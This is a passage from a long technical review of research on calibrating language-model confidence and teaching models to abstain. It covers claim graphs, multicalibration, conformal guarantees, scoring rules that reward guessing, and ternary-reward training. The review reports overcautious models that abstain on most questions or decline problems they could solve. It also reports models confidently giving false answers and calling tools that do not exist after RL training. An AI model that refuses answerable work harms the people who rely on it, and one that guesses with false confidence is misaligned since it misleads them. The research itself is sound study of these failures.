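Temperature scaling closed most of the gap on the last two benchmarks, but the graph still had a lower ECE than every other method on all three, including one based on token probabilities from a substitute model. On SWE-bench Verified, temperature scaling made the graph's calibration worse. The temperature came from a development set of synthetic software repairs and office workflows, so this is a small case of distribution shift.

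The baselines were again calibrated with a temperature but no intercept, so their overconfident scores couldn't fall as low as the 39% success rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym, whereas a product can. Platt scaling, which includes an intercept, might have closed more of the gap.

The graph was no better than the direct question at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, and on SWE-bench Verified it was clearly worse. Using each benchmark's success rate as the prediction for all its runs would give Brier scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graph scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 before rescaling. It did not require the success rates, which is useful for anyone deploying a new agent, but these scores are weak evidence that the graph can identify which runs failed.

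Much of the improvement in ECE seems to come from multiplying the claims' confidences. On development data from EnterpriseOps-Gym, using the lowest claim's confidence instead of the product gave a better AUROC (0.72 against 0.67) but a much worse ECE (0.28 against 0.13). Multiplying many numbers just below 1 lowers an inflated confidence whether or not the claims are independent, and it can lower it too far. When GPT-5.6 Sol built and scored the graphs, average confidence on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 15%, far below the success rate.

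The graphs were often flawed. Three judge models rated, on average, only 42% to 64% of the checked claims in Qwen's graphs for this benchmark as necessary for success, and every unnecessary claim can lower the product. In another run, the agent tried a forbidden status code, got an error and corrected it. The graph recorded the error but not the correction, so the successful run got a confidence of 0.08.

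A reader can find such a mistake by following the low number to its claim and the cited step, which a single score doesn't allow. With Qwen, a graph costs $0.04 to $0.07, while producing a run costs $0.15 to $1.06 on average, depending on the benchmark.

### Calibration within groups

A correction can be right on average but wrong for an identifiable kind of answer, as with the pooled correction for 5-step and 30-step problems. Multicalibration prevents this for a chosen list of groups, which may overlap, by requiring the share of right answers to match the confidence within each group at each confidence level. If one group is answers to medical questions and another is answers whose reasoning expresses doubt, then 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence must be right in each group.

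Earlier work on language models defined groups by topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the reasoning chain. Another model answers yes-or-no questions about each chain, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or independently checks a step.

Qwen3-8B's answers to questions on computer security illustrate the need to judge reliability from the whole reasoning trace. Among answers whose confidence was between 70% and 80% after a topic-based correction, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning chain included several plausible answers, and 91% for the other 53 answers. The example covers fewer than 100 answers, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

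The algorithm starts from an existing confidence score. It finds the group and confidence level with the largest value of

(share of all answers affected) × (confidence − accuracy)².

It then replaces the confidence of those answers with their observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small enough. Without rounding, each replacement lowers the Brier score on the labelled examples by exactly this value. Two answers that started with the same confidence can end up with different confidences, so this kind of post-hoc calibration can improve the ranking.

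These are the Brier scores on new answers. PopQA, like TriviaQA, consists of factual questions.

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, grouping answers by how the model reasoned was more useful than grouping them by topic, and adding topics to the reasoning groups hardly helped. The reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, although the fitting didn't use topic labels. In six MMLU topics, among answers that started at 90% to 100% confidence, those whose chains expressed uncertainty were right less often than a single pooled correction predicted, and the others were right more often.

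Fedorova and colleagues prove that a group can help only if it contains information about the remaining errors, so adding groups doesn't guarantee a lower error. Each group also needs enough labelled answers of its own. Each predictor did best on the benchmark that supplied its labels.

The method can work even if the chain doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the chain's properties predict errors. Because the scores aren't used in training, they also don't teach the model to suppress signs of uncertainty. Using them as a reward could have that effect.

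### Scoring a chain before it ends

A process reward model estimates, after each step, the probability that a chain will end in the right answer. To label its training data, researchers cut a chain off after a step, have a model finish it N times, and record the fraction of right answers, K/N.

This share depends on which model finishes the chain. Suppose the working for the counting problem has just given 334 multiples of 3. A strong model might notice the slip and reach 457 in 12 of 16 attempts, and a weak model in only 4. If a process reward model learned from the strong model's attempts and predicts 0.80, its estimate is 0.55 too high for the weak model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split such an error into two parts:

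r − q_weak = (r − q_strong) + (q_strong − q_weak).

Here r is the prediction and the q's are the two models' success rates. The reward model's own error is 0.05, and switching models adds 0.50.

In tests on mathematics problems with images, the prediction errors centred on zero when the model that produced the training labels also finished the chains. The errors still varied, and they were larger on geometry problems from a set left out of training. When a weaker model finished the chains, the predictions were too high on average.

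*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that uncalibrated process reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and on AIME. Fine-tuning them for calibration brought the average error close to zero. The reward model built on Qwen was poorly calibrated at first but ended up better calibrated than the other two tested, so poor initial calibration doesn't reliably predict poor calibration after fine-tuning.

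Qiao and colleagues train several reward models together, give more weight to the ones they expect to be reliable on a given chain, and then shift weight towards the lower predictions. They report that this makes the estimates more accurate. But lowering the predictions would be a mistake for a model stronger than the one used to produce the labels.

A reliable estimate for an unfinished chain would also let a system stop early. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, propose stopping as soon as

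V < r,

where V is the probability that the finished answer will be right and r is the reward for abstaining, on a scale that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the break-even rule from the introduction, applied before each new token.

A small network estimates V from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. It is trained to predict, at every position, whether the chain's final answer was right, so nobody has to finish the chain many times or grade its steps. The network has only about 10,000 parameters and adds almost no computation when the model runs.

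If V is exact, the rule's average reward is at least r and at least that of always finishing, but the rule can still stop too soon. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and success is worth 1. A chain has a 40% chance of success, and the next step will settle whether the approach works. Stopping now gives 0.5. Continuing for one step and stopping only if the approach has failed gives an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues subtract a term for this loss when they compare their rule with one that decides at a fixed position.

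In experiments, the rule did better than the alternatives. Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. At that abstention rate, Phi-3 would give 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones on 1,000 problems, instead of 160 and 840 without abstaining. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, against 75% for the best alternative.

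Neither model is one of the newer ones that reason at length and often correct their own mistakes. Stopping those models too soon could do more harm, because they might have fixed the error. The experiments also didn't cover agents. *Last Step Matters* found that the confidence agents stated halfway through a task was a poor predictor of failure.

### What a guarantee needs

An operator can't tell from even a good score how often the released answers will be wrong. Conformal selection can limit the expected share of wrong answers among those released to a target α, whichever score is used. It assumes that the labelled and new answers are exchangeable, which roughly means that only chance decided which ones received labels.

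The method compares each new answer with the labelled answers that turned out wrong. If there are n₀ of these, the new answer gets

p = (1 + number of wrong labelled answers that score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1).

A small p means that few known errors scored as high as this answer. The method sorts the m new answers by increasing p, finds the largest k for which the k-th p is at most αk/m, and releases the first k answers.

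*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows why this method often releases nothing when labels are scarce. With n₀ labelled errors, the smallest possible p is 1/(n₀ + 1), so for a target α the method must release either at least 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the new answers or none. With a target of 10%, that minimum share is 40% for 24 labelled errors and 100% for 9. For 6 it exceeds 100%, so the method can never release anything.

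The number of errors in the labelled set therefore limits the method, and good models make few errors. Balaji tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, using 67 to 158 labelled problems for each. Six of the seven made 6 to 24 errors. With the target set to each model's own error rate, the method released no answers in 74% of the trials on average. It worked reliably only for the weakest model, which made 108 errors.

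Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the operator wants at most 5% errors among the best-scoring half of its answers. The formula then requires at least 39 labelled errors, or about 390 labelled answers. These are easy to get for school mathematics, where a program can do the grading, but hard to get for work that only an expert can judge.

Another kind of guarantee is that, with 90% probability, the error rate above a fixed threshold is at most α. If α is 10%, certifying a single threshold requires at least 22 labelled answers above it, all of them correct. Testing 20 thresholds raises that minimum to 51, because it's more likely that one of them will pass by luck.

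Such a guarantee counts every trial without a certificate as a success. A procedure that issues certificates in only 5% of trials can therefore meet a 10% limit on failures even if every certificate is wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, though usually by a small margin. An improved procedure raised the average share of answers released from 5% to 16% when the target was three quarters of the model's error rate.

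These guarantees also no longer hold when the questions change. Balaji applied thresholds fitted on GSM8K to six other question sets, in 72 combinations of model, score and task. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Typically, the error rate among released answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the threshold barely lowered it.

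Choosing answers by their score can have a similar effect. Balaji also sampled up to 32 chains per problem and kept the highest-scoring one. In the worst case, the error rate among released answers rose to 1.52 times the target, because the selection favoured wrong answers that happened to score well.

### More samples and the same mistake

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals, and it needs labels only to set a threshold or a scale. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They compared three scores: the average verbalised confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, the share of samples that gave that answer, and the mean of the two. The table shows the AUROC for each score.

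| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related fields | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalised confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mean of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mean of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples scored on both stated confidence and agreement between answers beat eight samples scored on either alone. The two scores evidently carry different information. A model may state high confidence in two answers that contradict each other, or give the same answer each time while stating doubt.

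Much of the average gain of 0.129 in mathematics comes from AIME, where AUROC rose by 0.23. AIME has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. On the two larger sets, AUROC rose by 0.07 and 0.09, close to the gains in other subjects.

Each extra sample is another full reasoning chain, which could run to 60,000 tokens in these experiments. A second sample roughly doubles the compute needed for an answer, and going from two samples to eight quadruples it for a gain of 0.02 to 0.04. Agents are even harder to sample, because a second run can cost another dollar and may act on files or records that the first run already changed.

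Agreement was also a much weaker sign of correctness when Del and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b spend the same token budget on a few long chains instead of many short ones. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen3's wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was switched on.

The combined score can't detect a mistake that every sample shares. If all eight chains report 456 with 95% confidence, the score is 0.975, the same as for a right answer with equally consistent support. More samples or more labels won't separate the two. Token probabilities won't help either if the model writes 334 as confidently as it would write 333. A tree of claims could isolate the first line for a separate check. A model that also rounds up would confirm the mistake, but dividing 1,000 by 3 with a calculator would catch it.

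## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

The methods described so far try to catch a model's doubtful answers after it has given them. Fewer would need catching if the model abstained when unsure, but most training and testing discourage this. Both usually give zero points for a wrong answer and for an abstention, so a model that is unsure can only improve its score by guessing.

### The exam argument

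Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A student who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points for giving it and nothing for leaving a blank. This is the break-even rule with λ = 0, and they acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Their more important claim is that most influential tests are scored this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, below a fair answer with made-up facts at 5 or 6.

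Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a test can favour guessing even if nobody trains on its questions.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues; *Nature* version, April 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA using two prompts. One contains only the question. The other adds that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

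| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But if each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

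GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen its abstentions well. When it could abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of the questions it had previously declined, but its accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points. If it did about as well as before on the other questions, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

### Rare facts

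In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this stage causes the model to make false statements even if the text contains none.

Producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because any model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice this classifier's. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier can rely only on what the training text mentioned.

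If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once estimates how much the text leaves out altogether. Capital cities appear many times, so the lower bound allows an error rate of zero, and models do rarely get them wrong.

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated in a different sense from the one used so far, namely that statements to which it gives a high probability make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. Later training can break this condition, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem therefore explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it answers anyway. It also has little bearing on the answer of 334 multiples of 3, which comes from a calculation error rather than a missing fact.

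### A lucky guess in reinforcement learning

RLVR creates the same incentive as the exam. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times. It guesses six times, gets one guess right by luck, and replies "I don't know" twice. The average reward is 1/8.

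| Reply | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Wrong guess | 5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.125 |

GRPO usually divides the last column by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the numbers but not their signs. Training therefore penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. It favors guessing overall, because the six guesses average +0.04. It also makes the whole chain that guessed correctly more likely, including any bad reasoning in it.

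Training with these rewards never reinforces "I don't know", because it earns 0, the lowest possible reward, and so can't score above the group's average. Training directly discourages abstaining only on problems that the model occasionally solves, since nothing changes when all eight replies earn 0. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time with four options, but only once in a thousand tries on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Most lucky answers to AIME problems therefore come from partly sound reasoning rather than pure chance. Ternary rewards remove the tie between abstaining and answering wrongly by giving abstention the higher reward.

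The habit of answering may also spread beyond the training problems. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with no tools involved, made a model more likely to call tools that didn't exist or didn't fit the task.

### Abstention before and after training for reasoning

The most widely cited measurement comes from *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions. More than 35,000 of these questions have no definite answer or lack the information needed for one. Some rest on false premises or ask for an opinion. Others are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted the context, like the counting problem without its upper limit. The main measure is the share of such questions on which a model abstains, and training for reasoning lowered it by 24% on average.

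That average comes from two comparisons, one between Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model s1.1. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning chains, so the 24% isn't a direct test of rewarding only correct answers.

Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, gives more direct evidence. Abstention mostly improved during supervised training and training on human preferences, then fell in the RLVR stage, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised training, so the reward can't be the only cause.

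Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable problems but didn't make it abstain more. On one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning chains often included expressions of doubt before a definite final answer, and s1.1 sometimes made up a number that was missing from the problem.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark mostly tests questions that no model could answer. Questions about events after a model's training data ends are a partial exception.

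Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward by training four small models with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterward. The other models also abstained less after training, though none had abstained often before it.

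They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable, and rewarded "I don't know" on those problems. The first number in each cell below is for standard training, and the second is for the mixture. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems, and SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are.

| Model | Abstained on UMWP | Abstained on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
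|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |

This is strong evidence that the reward matters, because the change was large for three of the four models and carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The smallest model did not abstain often unless unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of its training.

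Shi and colleagues also claim that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge, which goes further than their results. The reward for "I don't know" was still 0 on every problem that had an answer, however unlikely the model was to find it. Training therefore rewarded the models for spotting missing information, but not for abstaining when their own calculations were doubtful. The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable versions.

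The mixture also lowered accuracy on harder problems, by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on a set of 40 competition problems. The accuracy figures don't show whether the lost points came from unnecessary abstentions or from new errors.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the prompt. A question might say that a mistake costs 3 points and "I don't know" costs nothing, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula, t / (1 − t), gives 3.)

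Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer avoids a dispute over how bad an error is. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high, and a model that guesses more scores best when it is low. If the penalty is stated, a single model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

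The *Nature* version tests this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models from 2025. It also tests a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The first two columns show accuracy without a stated rule, and the others show the average score when each error subtracts 1 point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty, rule hidden | Penalty, rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
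|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the score includes the penalty, the check helps every model. Stating the rule also raises every score without the check, so the models do respond to the rule.

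Kalai and colleagues report that checking helps even when the stated penalty is zero, but for that case they used a different check, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. Their result shows that a system can adapt to a stated rule, not that the same check works under every rule.

The models were still overconfident. They abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with one exception. But without the check, all four scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

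Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model might follow the rule well in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Current models on tests that penalise errors

Some tests already penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that never answers scores 0. Kalai and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model, uses a score with the same penalty.

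The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. A model can have a low rate because it rarely answers. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters.

At the launch in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but ranked third on Artificial Analysis's net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Opus 4.7. When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, the best net score was 54.

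The table fills in missing values by arithmetic from the published ones. The last column applies a penalty of 3 to the same answers.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 | −13 |
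| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the October scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 answered somewhat more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors. Even with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it would score about 18 points, which is better than never answering. The overconfidence in the *Nature* experiment is therefore not inherent to large models.

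A model can get a higher net score without being better at abstaining. GPT-5.5 scored 30 points more than GPT-5 despite a higher hallucination rate, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mainly test recall, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model will abstain when it should after long reasoning. A model may decline to give a person's birthday that was not in its training data and still miss a wrong number at the start of a long calculation.

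### Reforming the benchmarks

In September 2026, Ravikumar argued that leaderboards should score abstentions separately from errors, publish each model's abstention rate, break results down by type of question, and report calibration. A single penalty for errors can't suit both creative writing and medical advice, so leaderboards would show scores at a range of penalties.

Ravikumar rescored older SimpleQA results for eight models to show how much penalizing errors can change a ranking. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38% right, but sixth when each error lost a model 1 point. It fell below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5% right but declined to answer three quarters of the questions. With a 2-point penalty, o1-preview fell from first to fifth. Never answering would have beaten all eight models at both penalties, so Ravikumar wants scores across a range of penalties rather than at one.

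Scoring abstentions also creates problems. In one re-examination of MMLU, 6.5% of the questions had errors. A model that sensibly declines a faulty question can score lower than one that repeats the answer key's mistake. A model might also abstain more often in some languages. That is reasonable if it is less accurate in those languages, but unfair if it declines questions it could answer equally well. Ravikumar therefore asks for accuracy on attempted questions to be reported alongside abstention rates, using questions of similar difficulty.

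Ravikumar's claim that reform is necessary is less clear. Companies have improved abstention by training models for honesty, even though most benchmarks stayed the same. Ravikumar replies that training for reasoning still makes abstention worse, but the main evidence is the 24% fall in two pairs of older models. The gains on AA-Omniscience could support either side. They show that models can improve while most tests reward guessing, but Artificial Analysis counted this benchmark in its headline index in September 2026, so developers already had a reason to improve on it.

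Changing how a leaderboard scores answers doesn't change the reward in RLVR unless developers train on the benchmark or copy its scoring. A company could publish its abstention rates and still train with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Even Ravikumar calls the reform insufficient. A stated penalty gives no information about which answers are wrong, so a model that is 95% confident in 456 should still give that answer when the penalty is 9. Better incentives help most when the model already has a usable signal that its answer may be wrong. GPT-5-mini seems to have had one for the questions it declined, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found signs of one in reasoning models given unsolvable problems. Where the signal is missing, the model has to learn it, and penalising errors during training at least gives it feedback on which of its answers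 are wrong.

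## Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to decide when to answer, instead of filtering its answers afterward. Early methods taught abstention from labelled examples. Many newer ones use reinforcement learning with a ternary reward, which is highest for a correct answer, lower for an abstention and lowest for an error. Such training has cut errors sharply in small models, sometimes with little loss of correct answers. But a small increase in the reward for abstaining can produce a model that never answers. GracefulRL, a method from October 2026, changes the training objective to prevent this.

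### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning (2024) is an early example of learning from labels. For the version they used as a comparison in *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model on the new answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

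The labels become outdated because they depend on what the model could do before training. Suppose the model starts the counting problem with 334 in every sample, so the label becomes "I don't know". If later training teaches the model to divide correctly, the label still trains it to decline a problem it can now solve. Conversely, if the model forgets a fact during training, the label still trains it to answer, and it learns to guess. The labels are also crude, since a question that the model answers correctly in 2% of its attempts will almost certainly count as known.

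Results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that labels marking which problems a model should decline can quickly go out of date during training. Reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, raised the accuracy of Granite-3.3-2B from 50% to 66%. By the end, the model could therefore solve roughly a third of the problems that labels made at the start would have marked as ones to decline.

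In other runs, Jha and colleagues relabelled the questions before reinforcement learning. One version of the model learned to decline every question it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, and another learned from "I don't know" labels on a random 30% of questions. With the same reward for abstaining, the R-Tuning version ended with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions, and the random version with 35%, 26% and 39%. The random labels worked better even though they were unrelated to what the model knew. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of refusals, because the R-Tuning labels left the model abstaining about 60% of the time and reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage. They report a test set of only about 100 questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

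### Rewarding abstention more than errors

Ternary rewards avoid stale labels because the model's current attempts determine whether training encourages abstention. TruthRL (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In the GRPO example, with one right guess, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know", the average reward with these values is −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. If five of the six guesses had been right, the average would be +0.5 and training would discourage abstaining.

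Pan and colleagues, who built on TruthRL, report that its training set has 656 factual questions, all of which have answers, though many are beyond the model's knowledge. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, used a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems and rewarded "I don't know" only on the unanswerable ones. Pan and colleagues credit the ternary reward with reducing hallucinations by 19.1%.

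Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give fuller results in *Honesty over Accuracy* for a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses λ points. For each value of λ, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH and tested it on 2,538 problems. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions, calculated from the other columns.

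| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 93.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 cut errors by nearly half and lowered accuracy by 1 point. At a penalty of 10, the model gave up about three right answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues chose when to stop each training run by its reward on the same problems, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new problems.

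They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 84% right and nearly all the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2%.

Some of those abstentions depended on the particular reasoning chain rather than on the puzzle. When Mohamadi and colleagues kept asking this model until it answered, up to 64 times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the new answers were therefore right, well above the break-even point of 50%.

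Another option is to ask the most cautious model first and pass the question to a less cautious one whenever it abstains. On MATH, a sequence of four models ending with the one trained at a penalty of 1 got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, almost the same as the last model alone.

### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and a user may not know the right penalty in advance. Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science. Kalai and colleagues, however, found that models responded to a stated penalty on SimpleQA, perhaps because a model can detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in its reasoning.

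Training with a stated penalty helped only a little. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The prompt included the penalty. The model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall. The varying penalty seems to have acted mainly as noise in the reward.

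In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) aimed for behavioural calibration, which means that a model answers when its chance of being right is at least a threshold t stated by the user, and declines otherwise. During training, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt, and subtracted t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer.

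Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to abstain, but about equally often at every threshold. Even at t = 0, where errors carry no penalty, it abstained so much that its accuracy fell below what ordinary training achieved. Large penalties may explain this. The penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 999 at t = 0.999, and its average over all thresholds is infinite. Until a model learns to use t, abstaining every time is the safest response. But these were preliminary runs of 60 training steps, and a longer run with a limit on the penalty might have worked.

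Wu and colleagues had more success when the model answered every question and stated a confidence p, and a program withheld the answer if p was below a threshold t. They rescaled the rewards to stay between −1 and 1 and averaged them over all thresholds. The averaged reward is y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 40% compared with 36%. But the decision to abstain was again made outside the model. The confidence also transferred imperfectly. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, but only 6% of answers were right and the calibration error was still 0.46.

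### Adjusting the reward for each question

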